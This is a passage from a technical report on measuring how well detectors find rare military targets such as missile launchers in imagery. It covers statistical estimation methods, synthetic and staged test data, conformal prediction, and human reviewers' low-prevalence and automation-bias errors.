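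The choice of surrogate matters most for hidden targets. If the detector acts as its own surrogate and scores a netted launcher at 0.05, the method assumes only a 5% chance that "no launcher" is wrong, so it will rarely pick that tile for labelling. Kossen and colleagues recommend a surrogate whose predictions can differ from those of the model under test, such as a group of networks or a different kind of model. A surrogate that detects wheel tracks might flag the netted launcher for checking. Kossen and colleagues' image tests included Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100, which have the same number of images in every class, so results on these datasets are weak evidence about rare classes.

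*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) chose each item to label from all those remaining and retrained its predictor along the way. Across eight datasets, this usually beat an older method that considers items in a fixed order, but simpler methods, including random sampling, sometimes did better. The usual variance formula could make the intervals too narrow when labels were few, so the paper added a correction. *CELEUS* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee for choosing labels adaptively from a fixed pool. Its intervals are valid for small samples and remain valid if testers check the result after every label.

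### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Testers can do the same with two detectors. If detector A finds a launchers, detector B finds b, and they have c in common, then c ÷ b is the share of B's launchers that A also found. If the detectors miss launchers independently, that share estimates A's recall, which gives the Lincoln–Petersen formula:

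estimated launchers = a × b ÷ c

Suppose A finds 18 launchers and B finds 15, with 14 in common. The estimated total is 18 × 15 ÷ 14 = 19.3 launchers, and A's estimated recall is 14 ÷ 15, or 93%, with an exact 95% interval of 68% to almost 100%. If B raises about as many false alarms as A, analysts need to label only about 2,000 tiles. Chapman's version, (a + 1) × (b + 1) ÷ (c + 1) − 1, where a and b are the two counts and c is the number in common, is better for small counts and still works when c is zero. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses both formulas to estimate how many actions by AI agents are missing from software logs.

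The Chinese missile-site search described earlier allows a rough check on real data. A public list contained 14 sites, and the best student searcher found 15 of the 16 known sites, so 13 or 14 of the student's finds were on the list. The formula gives 16.2 sites if the overlap was 13 and 15 if it was 14, both close to the 16 known. Sites hidden well enough to escape both the list's compilers and the student would not affect the estimate.

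*Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), which worked out the statistics for two people searching for papers to include in a literature survey, warns against assuming that everything is equally easy to find. That assumption is usually false for military targets. For example, each detector might find 90% of launchers in the open but only 10% of those under netting, with the detectors' misses otherwise unrelated.

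| | Launchers | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 20 | 18 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Under nets | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 20 | 16.4 |

The formula gives 20 × 20 ÷ 16.4 = 24 launchers instead of the true 40, and puts A's recall at 82% instead of 50%. Estimating the netted launchers separately doesn't solve the problem, because the detectors probably won't find any of the same ones. Chapman's formula would then give eight netted launchers instead of the true 20.

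When two detectors miss the same targets, their estimated recall is too high, which is the more dangerous error in a safety claim. Two networks trained on the same 24 images are therefore a poor pair. A radar detector and an optical detector should share fewer blind spots, though both will miss a launcher in a tunnel.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 to combine a few human labels with many model predictions. The estimate is the average prediction on unlabelled items plus the average error on labelled ones:

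estimate = average prediction on U unlabelled items + average of (label − prediction) on L labelled items

variance = variance of the predictions ÷ U + variance of (label − prediction) ÷ L

The second term of the estimate removes any consistent bias in the predictions. The labelled items must be a random sample of the same population, and the predictor must not have been trained on them.

The method works well for common outcomes. Suppose the agency also has a detector for ordinary trucks and wants to estimate its precision, the share of its detections that are correct. A second model estimates the probability that each detection is correct. Its average prediction on 10,000 unlabelled detections is 0.65, and it overestimates by an average of 0.05 on the labelled detections, so the agency estimates precision at 60%. With labels alone, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 per label, and a standard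 error of two percentage points requires 0.24 ÷ 0.0004 = 600 labels. If the predictions have a variance of 0.18 and their errors a variance of 0.06, the first term of the variance formula is 0.18 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000018. That leaves 0.000382 for the second term, which requires 0.06 ÷ 0.000382 ≈ 157 labels, about a quarter as many.

If the predictions are poor, this basic version can be worse than using the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies every prediction by a weight λ (lambda), where 0 ignores the predictions and 1 gives the formula above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that with a suitable λ, the variance is never higher than with labels alone. But testers have to estimate λ from the same few labels, which adds noise.

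In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) combine the method with active testing and suggest fixing λ at 1 or ½. If true and predicted losses vary by similar amounts, λ = 1 reduces the variance when the correlation between the two versions of the estimate is above 0.5, and λ = ½ reduces it when the correlation is above 0.25. In their experiments on image classification and tables of data, the combined method estimated losses more accurately than existing ones.

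The basic method fails badly for the launchers. Suppose each flagged tile counts as a prediction of 1 and every other tile as 0, and experts label 3,000 tiles chosen at random from the whole million. The average prediction corresponds to 1,018 launchers across the million tiles. The random sample will probably contain no launchers and about three false alarms.

| False alarms in the sample | Estimated launchers |
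|---|---|
| 2 | 351 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | −315 |

One more or one fewer false alarm changes the answer by 333 launchers. The agency would do far better to label the detections first, then use the remaining labels on tiles that scored just below the threshold.

### AI models as labellers

A cheaper option is to let an AI model supply the labels. Pinterest, the image-sharing company, does this to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that the company draws a sample every day by importance sampling and labels it with a language model that can read images. Labelling this way is about 15 times faster than human review alone and costs less than a tenth as much. Before using the model for a policy, the company checks the model's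 answers against the majority vote of three people.

As with human labellers, the main danger is false positives, which can outnumber the correct labels when targets are rare. Testers who know the labeller's recall r and false positive rate f can correct for this:

true share = (share labelled positive − f) ÷ (r − f)

In the launcher search, an AI labeller with the same recall (90%) and false positive rate (f = 0.1%) as the detector would label about 1,018 of the million tiles as launchers. The formula corrects this to the true count of 20. But if the testers think f is 0.09%, the formula gives 131 launchers, and if they think it is 0.11%, the result is negative. Even a relative error of 1% in f shifts the result by 11 launchers. Measuring f that precisely would take about ten million human labels on empty tiles, ten times the number of tiles in the search.

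Most research on correcting AI labels concerns more common outcomes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), for example, compares six estimators on 2,000 simulated items with about 20, 100 or 200 human labels, but the share of positive items is never below 10%.

An AI labeller may also share the detector's blind spots, particularly if both started from the same pretrained network. If both miss netted launchers, those launchers won't be counted as misses, and the measured recall will be too high. It is safer to use the labeller's scores to choose which tiles an analyst sees, and have the analyst label them.

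### When the sample doesn't match the search

Weights of 1 ÷ p are useful only if testers know p. The agency doesn't know it for its 40 archive images, because analysts found those launchers through tips, earlier detections and luck. If analysts looked at known bases 100 times as often as at woodland, the 40 images mostly show launchers at bases, and any recall figure based on them mostly measures recall at bases. Testers can correct this afterwards only if somebody recorded which images the analysts opened and why. Guessing p is risky. If testers guess one in ten when the true value is one in 100, they count a launcher as ten launchers instead of 100.

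Corrections also go out of date. In the truck example, the second model overestimated precision by 0.05. Suppose the labelled sample came from dry ground, and that in snow the model's average prediction is still 0.65 but it overestimates by 0.30. The agency would still report 60% precision when the true figure was 35%, and the large number of unlabelled detections would make the estimate look reliable. Labelling a small random sample from each new season or region is the only direct protection.

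Even with a perfect count of the launchers a detector missed in one search, testers would know little about how it will perform in the next. If they could prove that it had found 18 of exactly 20 launchers, they would know its recall in that search. But if those 20 are treated as a sample of the launchers it will meet elsewhere, the interval for its recall is still 68% to 99%. These methods reduce the work of finding and checking targets, but they can't increase the number of targets.

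### Defence use

Defence agencies have supported some of this research. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), which uses a model's predictions to choose which examples to label and to correct the estimate, acknowledges grants from the US Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Office. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit ran the xView2 competition that produced the damaged-building detector in the Palu experiment. Neither is evidence that an armed force has used the methods to test a detector. Goupilleau and colleagues, at the French defence imagery company Preligens, come closer to operational work, but they chose labels to train an aircraft detector rather than to measure its performance.

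None of the military and intelligence cases described so far reports an estimate of this kind, although agencies may make them in classified tests.

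## Synthetic, simulated and staged test data

An agency that can't find more real images of a launcher could make new ones by simulating them on a computer or by parking vehicles in front of a real sensor. Simulated images often help to train a detector, but using them to measure how well the detector works is much harder to justify.

### Ways to make more images

The cheapest way to make new test images is to alter real ones. Developers flip, shift or brighten them, or cut a launcher from its gravel pad and paste it into woodland. The altered image keeps the launcher's true shape, and pasting can break the link between launchers and gravel. But it still shows the same launcher from the same side, and some alterations produce images that no sensor would record. In a radar image, shadows always fall away from the radar, so rotating the image can point them in an impossible direction.

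A radar simulator starts with a three-dimensional computer model of the vehicle, calculates how each surface would reflect a radar pulse, and forms an image from the echoes. Developers can choose any viewing angle and know exactly what each image shows. Simulation can also be fast. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes a simulator that makes 21,600 images in under ten minutes. The images leave out any details missing from the computer model, which might include dents, mud or a fuel drum tied to the back.

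Rendering does the same for cameras, often with software built for video games. Developers set the weather, season and time of day, and the software calculates the light and shadows. Rendered surfaces tend to be too uniform. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, cite a finding that synthetic images vary less in fine detail than real ones.

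Generative models can produce pictures of a vehicle without a computer model of it. A diffusion model, now a common kind, starts from random noise and removes it in steps until the picture fits a written description. It renders surroundings such as dust or evening light well, but it may give a truck the wrong number of wheels. General-purpose models are also trained on few pictures of military vehicles, so developers have to fine-tune them on real pictures of the target, which are already scarce.

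For radar, developers can guide a generative model with a three-dimensional vehicle model. *PriSAR* (2026) trained such a generative model on 1,870 real images taken every 10° around the vehicles, then generated the views halfway between, each only 5° from a real one. An agency with a few launcher images would have to fill far larger gaps. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes researchers' attempts to do this using outlines taken from three-dimensional models.

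### SAMPLE's matched pairs

The US Air Force Research Laboratory released a dataset called SAMPLE in 2019 to help researchers study how simulated radar images differ from real ones. The public part has 1,345 pairs of images covering ten types of vehicle. Each pair is a real radar image from MSTAR and a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle.

The radar's wavelength was about 3 cm, so even a small open hatch could change the image. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* explains that, to make the pairs match, the laboratory's researchers compared each computer model with photographs and notes from the original radar collection, and adjusted its doors, hatches and equipment until the model matched them. They did not try to reproduce the ground, and the simulated vehicles stand on flat, empty terrain. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024)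 describes this terrain as a uniform rough surface whose speckle and reflections differ visibly from those of the real background.

A network trained on real images from MSTAR identifies the ten types almost perfectly at a similar viewing angle. When the researchers trained only on simulated images, accuracy on real images fell sharply. They set other researchers three problems: training with no real images, with very few of each type, or with real images of only some types.

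The last problem is closest to the agency's, since the agency has plenty of real truck images and hardly any of launchers. Adding simulated launchers creates a new shortcut. If nearly all the launchers in the training set are simulated and all the trucks are real, the network can separate them by the texture of the ground. It may then classify a real launcher as a truck. Developers can reduce this risk by simulating trucks and empty ground as well, so that signs of simulation no longer reveal the label.

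Later work has narrowed the gap. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports almost 88% accuracy on real MSTAR images for a network trained on images from two simulators. Networks trained on real images reach 99%, but the lower figure may be better evidence that the network recognises vehicles. A network trained only on simulated images cannot have learned which patch of real ground goes with which vehicle, unless its developers tuned it on MSTAR.

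An agency should expect a larger gap than SAMPLE's. The public images cover only about a fifth of the directions a radar could view a vehicle from, and they include no variants of any vehicle type, so the 539 test images show very few different vehicles. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* adds that operational users are unlikely to have computer models as closely matched as SAMPLE's. For a hidden launcher, for example, an agency would have no photographs of the hatches taken as the radar passed over.

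### Mixing real and synthetic images

Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues (2020), in *RarePlanes*, measured the gap for satellite photographs. Their real images contained about 14,700 aircraft at 112 locations in 22 countries. They rendered another 50,000 images of 15 locations, containing about 630,000 aircraft. They trained the same detectors on different mixtures of the two and tested them on real images only. The table gives average precision for one detector.

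| Training images | Any aircraft | Any aircraft, looser box matching | Small, medium and large civil aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the real ones | 73.3 | 96.8 | 68.2 |
| Synthetic, then about 10% of the real ones | 69.2 | 95.3 | 63.1 |
| Synthetic only | 54.9 | 87.0 | 35.9 |

The detector trained only on synthetic images found most aircraft, but it also reported snow patches, ground markings and airport vehicles as aircraft. It did worst at telling aircraft sizes apart. Adding a tenth of the real images recovered about three-quarters of the lost performance in the first column and more in the last.

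The experiment did not include a detector trained on the same 10% of real images alone, so it can't show how much the synthetic images contributed or establish that they can replace 90% of real ones. A tenth of the real training set also contained perhaps a thousand aircraft, far more than 40 launchers. The test was fairly easy too. Every real image tile contained at least one aircraft, so the test left out the empty ground that causes most false alarms in a wide search, and the same airfield could appear in both training and test images on different dates.

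Fokkinga and colleagues included the missing comparison in their study of 15 types of military vehicle. They fine-tuned a separate diffusion model for each type on the same eight or 24 real photographs they gave the detector, then generated 150 new images per type. They also rendered 150 images per type from 3D models. In a guided version of the diffusion method, they used outlines of those 3D models to control the vehicle's pose, because written prompts such as "front three-quarter view" often had no effect.

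| Training images | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and guided generated | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Real and rendered | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, guided generated and rendered | 82.7 | 89.3 |

The best mixture with eight photographs scored almost as well as 24 photographs alone. In this experiment, adding 300 synthetic images of each type helped about as much as 16 more photographs. Rendered images alone scored only 26.6, so the eight photographs made a large difference.

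The gains may be smaller for the launcher. By default, the diffusion model tended to generate close-up views from the front, like those in the test set, whereas a satellite detector needs small views from above. The researchers ran each experiment with three different random seeds, but this doesn't show how much the scores depend on which eight photographs they had. The "eight-photograph" detector also relied on ten validation photographs of each type, making 18 in total for each.

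Hofmeijer and colleagues report that several studies gained more from varying the lighting, backgrounds and poses in synthetic images than from making the images more realistic. They suggest that a few real images help so much because they correct shortcuts the model has learned from flaws in the synthetic ones.

### Why testing is different

All these experiments used real test images, so if the generated vehicles had been poor, the scores would have shown it. An agency that tests on synthetic launchers does not have this check, because it lacks the real launcher images needed to show whether the synthetic ones are good enough.

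Suppose the detector finds 9,500 of 10,000 simulated launchers. The uncertainty from random sampling is less than half a percentage point, but the agency wants to know about real launchers:

recall on real launchers = recall on simulated launchers − simulation gap

If the detector also finds 18 of 20 real launchers, its real recall is between about 68% and 99%. Simulated recall could therefore exceed real recall by as much as 27 percentage points or fall short of it by as much as four, and testing on more simulated launchers would not narrow that range.

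Matching real images with simulated ones helps only a little and takes a lot of work. Suppose the agency builds a simulated twin of each of the 20 real images, as the Air Force did for SAMPLE, and the detector gives the same answer on both images in every pair. With 95% confidence, it would then miss the real launcher but find its twin in at most 14% of cases. If the twins are typical of all 10,000 simulated launchers, recall on real launchers is at least 95% − 14% = 81%. The agency could have claimed at least 78% without the simulations, just from finding 19 of the 20 real launchers.

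In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) make the best argument for synthetic test data. They train a generative model on the real test set, then use it to create many more examples of a small group, such as older Black people in a dataset about adults. In their experiments, the synthetic examples gave more accurate estimates of a model's performance on small groups than the few real examples did. This can work because the generator learns patterns from the whole test set and applies them to the small group.

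Van Breugel and colleagues' method is mainly for tables of data, where patterns such as the link between age and income may hold across groups. An agency could perhaps use truck images to learn how snow covers a vehicle, but truck images can't show what the launcher's tube looks like from above. The method trains several generators and calculates a margin of error from how much their results differ. If all the generators learn from the same ten launcher images, their results can be similar even when they are wrong.

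Generating more images from those ten also makes the result look more precise than it is. If the detector finds 900 of 1,000 generated launchers, the binomial interval is 88% to 92%. But if the images are 100 variations on each of ten real launchers, with a correlation of 0.5 between variations, they provide only as much information as about 20 independent images, even before allowing for any errors by the generator.

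### Using synthetic images to look for weaknesses

Synthetic tests are more useful for finding where a detector might fail. Developers can render the same launcher in the same place with and without snow, so any change in the score comes from the simulated snow. Real archives rarely allow such a controlled comparison.

In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), Panev, Jeon and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory used synthetic images to find weaknesses in object detectors. They generated 5,453 images of vehicles and scenes from above and ran nine detectors on them. Urban scenes gave below-average scores for all nine detectors, and industrial scenes for seven. Adding roughly 2,000 real training images of each weak type of scene raised scores by up to 13.4 percentage points.

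Those gains came from testing on the same generated images, so they show that photographs of real cities help a detector find cars in generated cities. It would be surprising if the photographs didn't also help it find cars in real cities, but these scores don't measure by how much.

When prompted to change only the weather, the generative model sometimes altered the cars too, so a lower score on an edited image might have nothing to do with the weather. The labels were also incomplete. Two AI models proposed 53,885 boxes around vehicles, and people accepted 58.5% of them. Because people only accepted or rejected proposed boxes, any vehicle that both models missed got no label.

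If the launcher detector fails in simulated snow, the agency has a good reason to look for real winter images, although the failure might only mean that the simulated snow was unrealistic. Passing the simulated test isn't enough for the agency to claim that the detector works in real snow.

### The Pentagon's checks with 20 real images

The Department of Defense guidebook on testing AI defines synthetic data to include altered and blended real images as well as simulations. It proposes several checks. Suppose the agency sets aside 20 of its 40 real launcher images for these checks.

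The first is to compare the structure of the real and synthetic image sets with principal components analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Testers turn the images into embeddings and run PCA separately on each set. If the real launchers differ mainly in viewing angle and the simulated ones mainly in brightness, the simulation probably has a flaw.

With 20 images, this check can catch only gross errors. An embedding might contain 768 numbers, but 20 images can differ in at most 19 independent directions, so they give no information about variation in the other 749. Even in a single direction, the true spread could be 24% smaller or 46% larger than the spread of the 20 images, if the values follow a bell curve. If one real launcher in ten has a net, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 images shows one, in which case testers wouldn't notice that the simulation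 lacks nets.

A comparison can also make simulated data look adequate when they are not. SAMPLE's makers used a related technique to map their real and simulated images. Most images of the same vehicle landed close together, with the real and simulated ones in slightly separate groups, and the researchers called the result promising. But networks trained only on the simulated images did far worse on real ones.

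The guidebook also advises testers to watch for diverging performance during training. If the score on synthetic images keeps rising while the score on real ones stalls, the network is probably learning features of the simulation. Suppose a detector's recall is 95% on simulated launchers, and testers flag a gap if it finds 16 or fewer of the 20 real ones. If recall on real launchers were also 95%, they would flag a gap by mistake less than 2% of the time. If it were only 80%, they would miss the gap 41% of the time. Checking performance on the 20 real images after every round of training also turns them into a validation set.

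Recording provenance works with any number of images. The agency should note who built each computer model and from what evidence, which version of the simulator or generative model produced each image, and which real pictures the developers used to fine-tune it. The last item matters most when examples are scarce. If a generative model has trained on one of the ten test launchers, its output may contain near copies of that launcher, and a detector trained on that output has in effect trained on part of the test. Panev and colleagues also warn that images from a commercial generative model become hard to reproduce if the company changes or withdraws the model.

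The guidebook suggests applying explanation techniques separately to real and synthetic images to see whether the model relies on the same features in both. A small set helps here because an analyst can inspect all 20 results. If the detector responds to the tube in simulated images but to the gravel in real ones, the agency has found a problem, though it can't tell how common it is.

The last check is accreditation, a formal decision that data are suitable for a specific use. The guidebook warns that it is hard to judge whether synthetic data support even one mission, let alone others, and that the simulator may need its own accreditation. When the Pentagon published the guidebook in February 2025, it had issued no official guidance on how to meet its requirement to accredit data.

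Limiting accreditation to one use works well when there are few real images, because the agency can limit its claim to what those images support. For example, it might accredit its simulated launchers for training a detector that searches dry ground and sends every detection to an analyst. Using the same simulated images in a test would be a new use and would need new evidence. That evidence is needed even where official rules allow synthetic data in an independent test set, because permission to include simulated launchers doesn't make them realistic.

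### Staging the data on Salisbury Plain

A field trial avoids the simulation gap because a real sensor records real vehicles. Testers also have a complete list of targets because the trial team placed them, so they know about a tank under a net even if no analyst can find it in the image. They can therefore measure how many netted tanks a detector misses, which is very difficult with archive images.

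Dstl ran such a trial on its range around Salisbury Plain and announced it in December 2022. Its staff drove tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and armoured personnel carriers into realistic positions in five areas of the range, among buildings and vehicles that posed no threat. Thales, MBDA, Leonardo, Lockheed Martin and Frazer-Nash recorded them with various optical and infrared sensors. Some recordings include camouflage and obscurants such as smoke. The Ministry of Defence owns the data and planned to share it with other defence suppliers.

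Using five areas could prevent the main fault in MSTAR, where each type of vehicle often had its own background, but only if every type appeared in several areas. Dstl doesn't say whether it did. The harmless vehicles also help test whether a detector can tell a tank from a lorry, and not only from grass.

Dstl doesn't say how many vehicles took part, but a trial can rarely use more than a few of each type. If there were 12 in total and the correlation between frames of the same vehicle was 0.5, the recordings would be equivalent to at most 24 independent images, however long they were. Having five companies record the same tank adds viewpoints and sensors without increasing the number of vehicles in the sample.

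All five areas are also part of the same landscape in southern England. A detector trained there could fail in desert, jungle or deep snow, as Maven's early models reportedly did when used on unfamiliar terrain. Repeating a trial in another country would mean moving armoured vehicles and sensor crews, which costs far more than changing the background in a simulator.

The third limit is that the trial had no real enemy. Dstl's staff could put up nets and smoke, but they were helping to build a dataset, not trying to survive an air attack. Dstl's announcement mentions no decoys. Real crews improvise armour, hide in barns and change their habits when they learn what a detector responds to. A later trial could imitate some of this by having a separate team try to defeat the detector, using dummies and any materials it likes.

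The companies kept access to the data so they could train their own software. The ministry would therefore need to hold back some vehicles and areas, or run another trial, for an independent test.

Staging the launcher itself would be harder, because the agency doesn't own one. It could build a full-size mock-up from its 40 images, but the mock-up would repeat any mistake in the agency's idea of the launcher, so a detector that found it every time might still miss real launchers. The mock-up would be more useful for comparisons. If satellites photographed it 20 times in the open and 20 times under a net, and the detector found it in 18 of the open images and six of the netted ones, the agency would have strong evidence that this net hides this mock-up. The agency would have to buy other nets and repeat the test to find out whether they work as well.

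## Handing doubtful cases to people

The agency could have the system pass doubtful tiles to an analyst instead of ignoring every tile that scores just below the threshold. This works only if the system can identify which tiles are doubtful and the analyst has some way to settle them.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, makes a classifier return a set of possible answers for each image. Suppose a classifier gives every tile three scores, for launcher, crane truck and empty ground, which add up to 1. The agency would proceed as follows.

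1. Collect a calibration set of labelled examples that played no part in training. Here it holds 19 launchers, 199 crane trucks and 9,999 empty tiles.
2. Give each example a strangeness value, which is 1 minus the classifier's score for the correct class. A launcher with a launcher score of 0.9 has a strangeness of 0.1.
3. Sort the values within each class from smallest to largest and find the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of examples. This value, a quantile, is the limit for that class. For 19 launchers it is the 19th and largest value, say 0.70. For crane trucks it is the 190th, say 0.55, and for empty ground the 9,500th, say 0.20.
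4. For a new tile, work out 1 minus the score for every class, and return each class whose result is within its limit.

| Launcher score | Crane truck score | Empty ground score | Classes returned | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Launcher | Analyst confirms the detection |
| 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | Launcher, crane truck | Analyst decides between them |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | None | Analyst looks, because the tile fits no class well |
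| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | Empty ground | Nobody looks |

The method keeps "launcher" in the set for at least 95% of launchers on average, provided that new launchers come from the same population as the 19 in the calibration set. If a new launcher and those 19 are sorted by strangeness, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. The set leaves out "launcher" only if the new one is the strangest, which has a probability of one in 20. The 95% figure holds even for a poor classifier, although a poor classifier will return long lists of classes and give the analyst a lot of work.

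With 18 launchers, the position in step 3 is 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 values. Keeping the 95% guarantee would then mean including "launcher" in the set for every tile, so the analyst would have to look at all one million. A useful 95% guarantee for one class therefore needs at least 19 calibration examples. With ten, the highest useful guarantee is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%.

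Even with 19 launchers, the 95% is an average over many possible calibration sets, and the agency has only one. Its coverage, the share of new launchers for which the prediction set includes "launcher", depends on which 19 it got. Coverage falls below a share c only if all 19 come from the least strange share c of launchers, which has probability c^19. Setting this probability to 5% gives c = 0.854, so coverage is below about 85% in one calibration in 20.

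| Calibration launchers | Average coverage | One calibration in 20 falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 95% | 85.4% |
| 39 | 95% | 88.4% |
| 99 | 95% | 91.0% |
| 999 | 95% | 93.8% |

To be 95% sure of at least 95% coverage, the agency would need 59 launchers and have to set the limit at the largest of their values. The no-miss rule requires the same number for a recall of 95%, because the arithmetic is the same. Using 19 of the 40 launcher images for calibration would also leave 21 for training and testing together. If the 40 images show only 15 different launchers, the agency doesn't have 19 independent examples.

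Developers sometimes calibrate on all classes together, which gives a much weaker guarantee that covers 95% of all tiles. Since only 20 tiles in a million show a launcher, the system could leave out the right answer for every one of them and still meet the guarantee. Calibrating launchers separately avoids this, but if one launcher in 20 stands under a net, coverage can still be 95% for launchers overall and zero for the netted ones.

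The guarantee also does not limit the analyst's workload. If the sets for 1% of the other tiles include "launcher", the analyst has to search about 10,000 tiles to find 19 launchers.

### Unfamiliar images

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because new launchers no longer come from the same population as the calibration ones. Suppose all 19 calibration launchers stood on dry ground, and snow halves every launcher's score. With a limit of 0.70, a launcher needs a score of at least 0.30 to stay in the set, so launchers that would have scored below 0.60 on dry ground now drop out. If these make up 40% of launchers, coverage in snow is about 60%, although the system still reports 95%.

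Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration images that resemble the new conditions. The developers have to know how much more common each kind of image has become, and weighting cannot help if the calibration set contains no snow. Weighting also leaves fewer usable examples. If five of the 19 launchers stood in snow and the new search is entirely over snow, the agency is in effect calibrating on five launchers, and the best guarantee it can get is five in six.

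Developers can add a separate check for images unlike the training data. The crudest version flags an image when the classifier's highest score is low, but this misses unfamiliar images that still get a high score. A better version measures the distance from the image's embedding to the nearest training embeddings. Ordinary tiles are plentiful, so developers can set the distance threshold precisely, for example to flag one ordinary tile in 1,000. Over a million tiles, that would roughly double the analyst's queue of 1,018 detections.

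Some measures of familiarity are unreliable. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the animals and vehicles.

The launcher search has two further difficulties. A launcher under a good camouflage net may look like ordinary woodland, so the system may not flag it as unfamiliar. A launcher in the open may look unfamiliar because the training data contained so few examples, and a system that discards unfamiliar images could then discard the launchers the agency is looking for. The system should send unfamiliar images to a person instead of discarding them.

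The check is more dependable for a whole search than for a single tile. If it normally flags one tile in 1,000 but flags one in 20 over a new region, the images have clearly changed, and the agency has learned this without labelling any of them. The agency then has good reason to distrust its earlier test results in that region, though a normal flag rate would not prove that those results still apply.

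### How people miss rare targets

Sending a tile to an analyst is useful only if the analyst recognises what it shows. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

In further experiments with X-ray images of luggage, published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that the effect came mainly from a change in how much evidence people wanted before they reported a target. People's ability to tell targets from other objects stayed much the same. This may explain why Gur and colleagues found no significant effect in 2003, when they varied the prevalence of abnormalities in chest images from 2% to 28%. They measured how well radiologists could separate normal from abnormal images,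 but not how much evidence the radiologists wanted before they called an image abnormal.

Training doesn't remove the problem. In a 2013 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, newly trained American airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare. In the same year, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reported a test in which they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast-screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

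The launcher analyst still faces a low-prevalence search after the detector has run, since only 18 of the 1,018 detections are real. If the analyst misses 30% of the real ones, the same share that the radiologists missed, the agency finds about 13 of the 20 launchers. Recall therefore falls from 90% for the detector alone to 63% for the detector and analyst together.

Airports deal with this partly by inserting fictitious weapons into X-ray images, which makes targets more common and shows who is missing them. Wolfe and colleagues also found that short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep reporting rare targets afterwards. To raise the share of launchers in the queue from 1.8% to 10%, the agency would have to insert 93 known launcher tiles. That would add only 9% to the reading time, but the agency has 40 images, so analysts would soon recognise them.

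### Automation bias

People can also trust a machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it properly, or to overlook something because the machine gave no alert. In 1999 Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some of them with an automated aid. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed 3% of those events, although both groups had the same instruments.

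Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias in a security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little about it were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The task's difficulty and participants' self-confidence also mattered. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the study is better evidence about who is prone to automation bias than about how often trained analysts show it.

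Closer evidence on experts again comes from medicine. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with advice presented as coming from an AI system. Some of the advice was deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

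Experience helped, but wrong advice still led the best group to the wrong answer more than half the time. If an agency assigns its newest analysts to clear detections because the work is tedious, it is probably choosing the people least able to resist a wrong detection.

The low-prevalence effect and automation bias cause opposite errors. An analyst who has rejected 50 false alarms in a row may also reject a real launcher, while one whose detector has been right 50 times in a row may accept a crane truck as a launcher. Improving a detector's precision may therefore replace one kind of human error with another, so testers have to measure the analyst's errors again after each large change to the detector.

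### The review load

The more detections there are, the less carefully an analyst can check each one. These are the working hours needed to check the 1,018 detections in the one-million-tile search.

| Time per detection | Hours for one reading | Hours for two independent readings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 20 seconds | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| 5 minutes | 85 | 170 |

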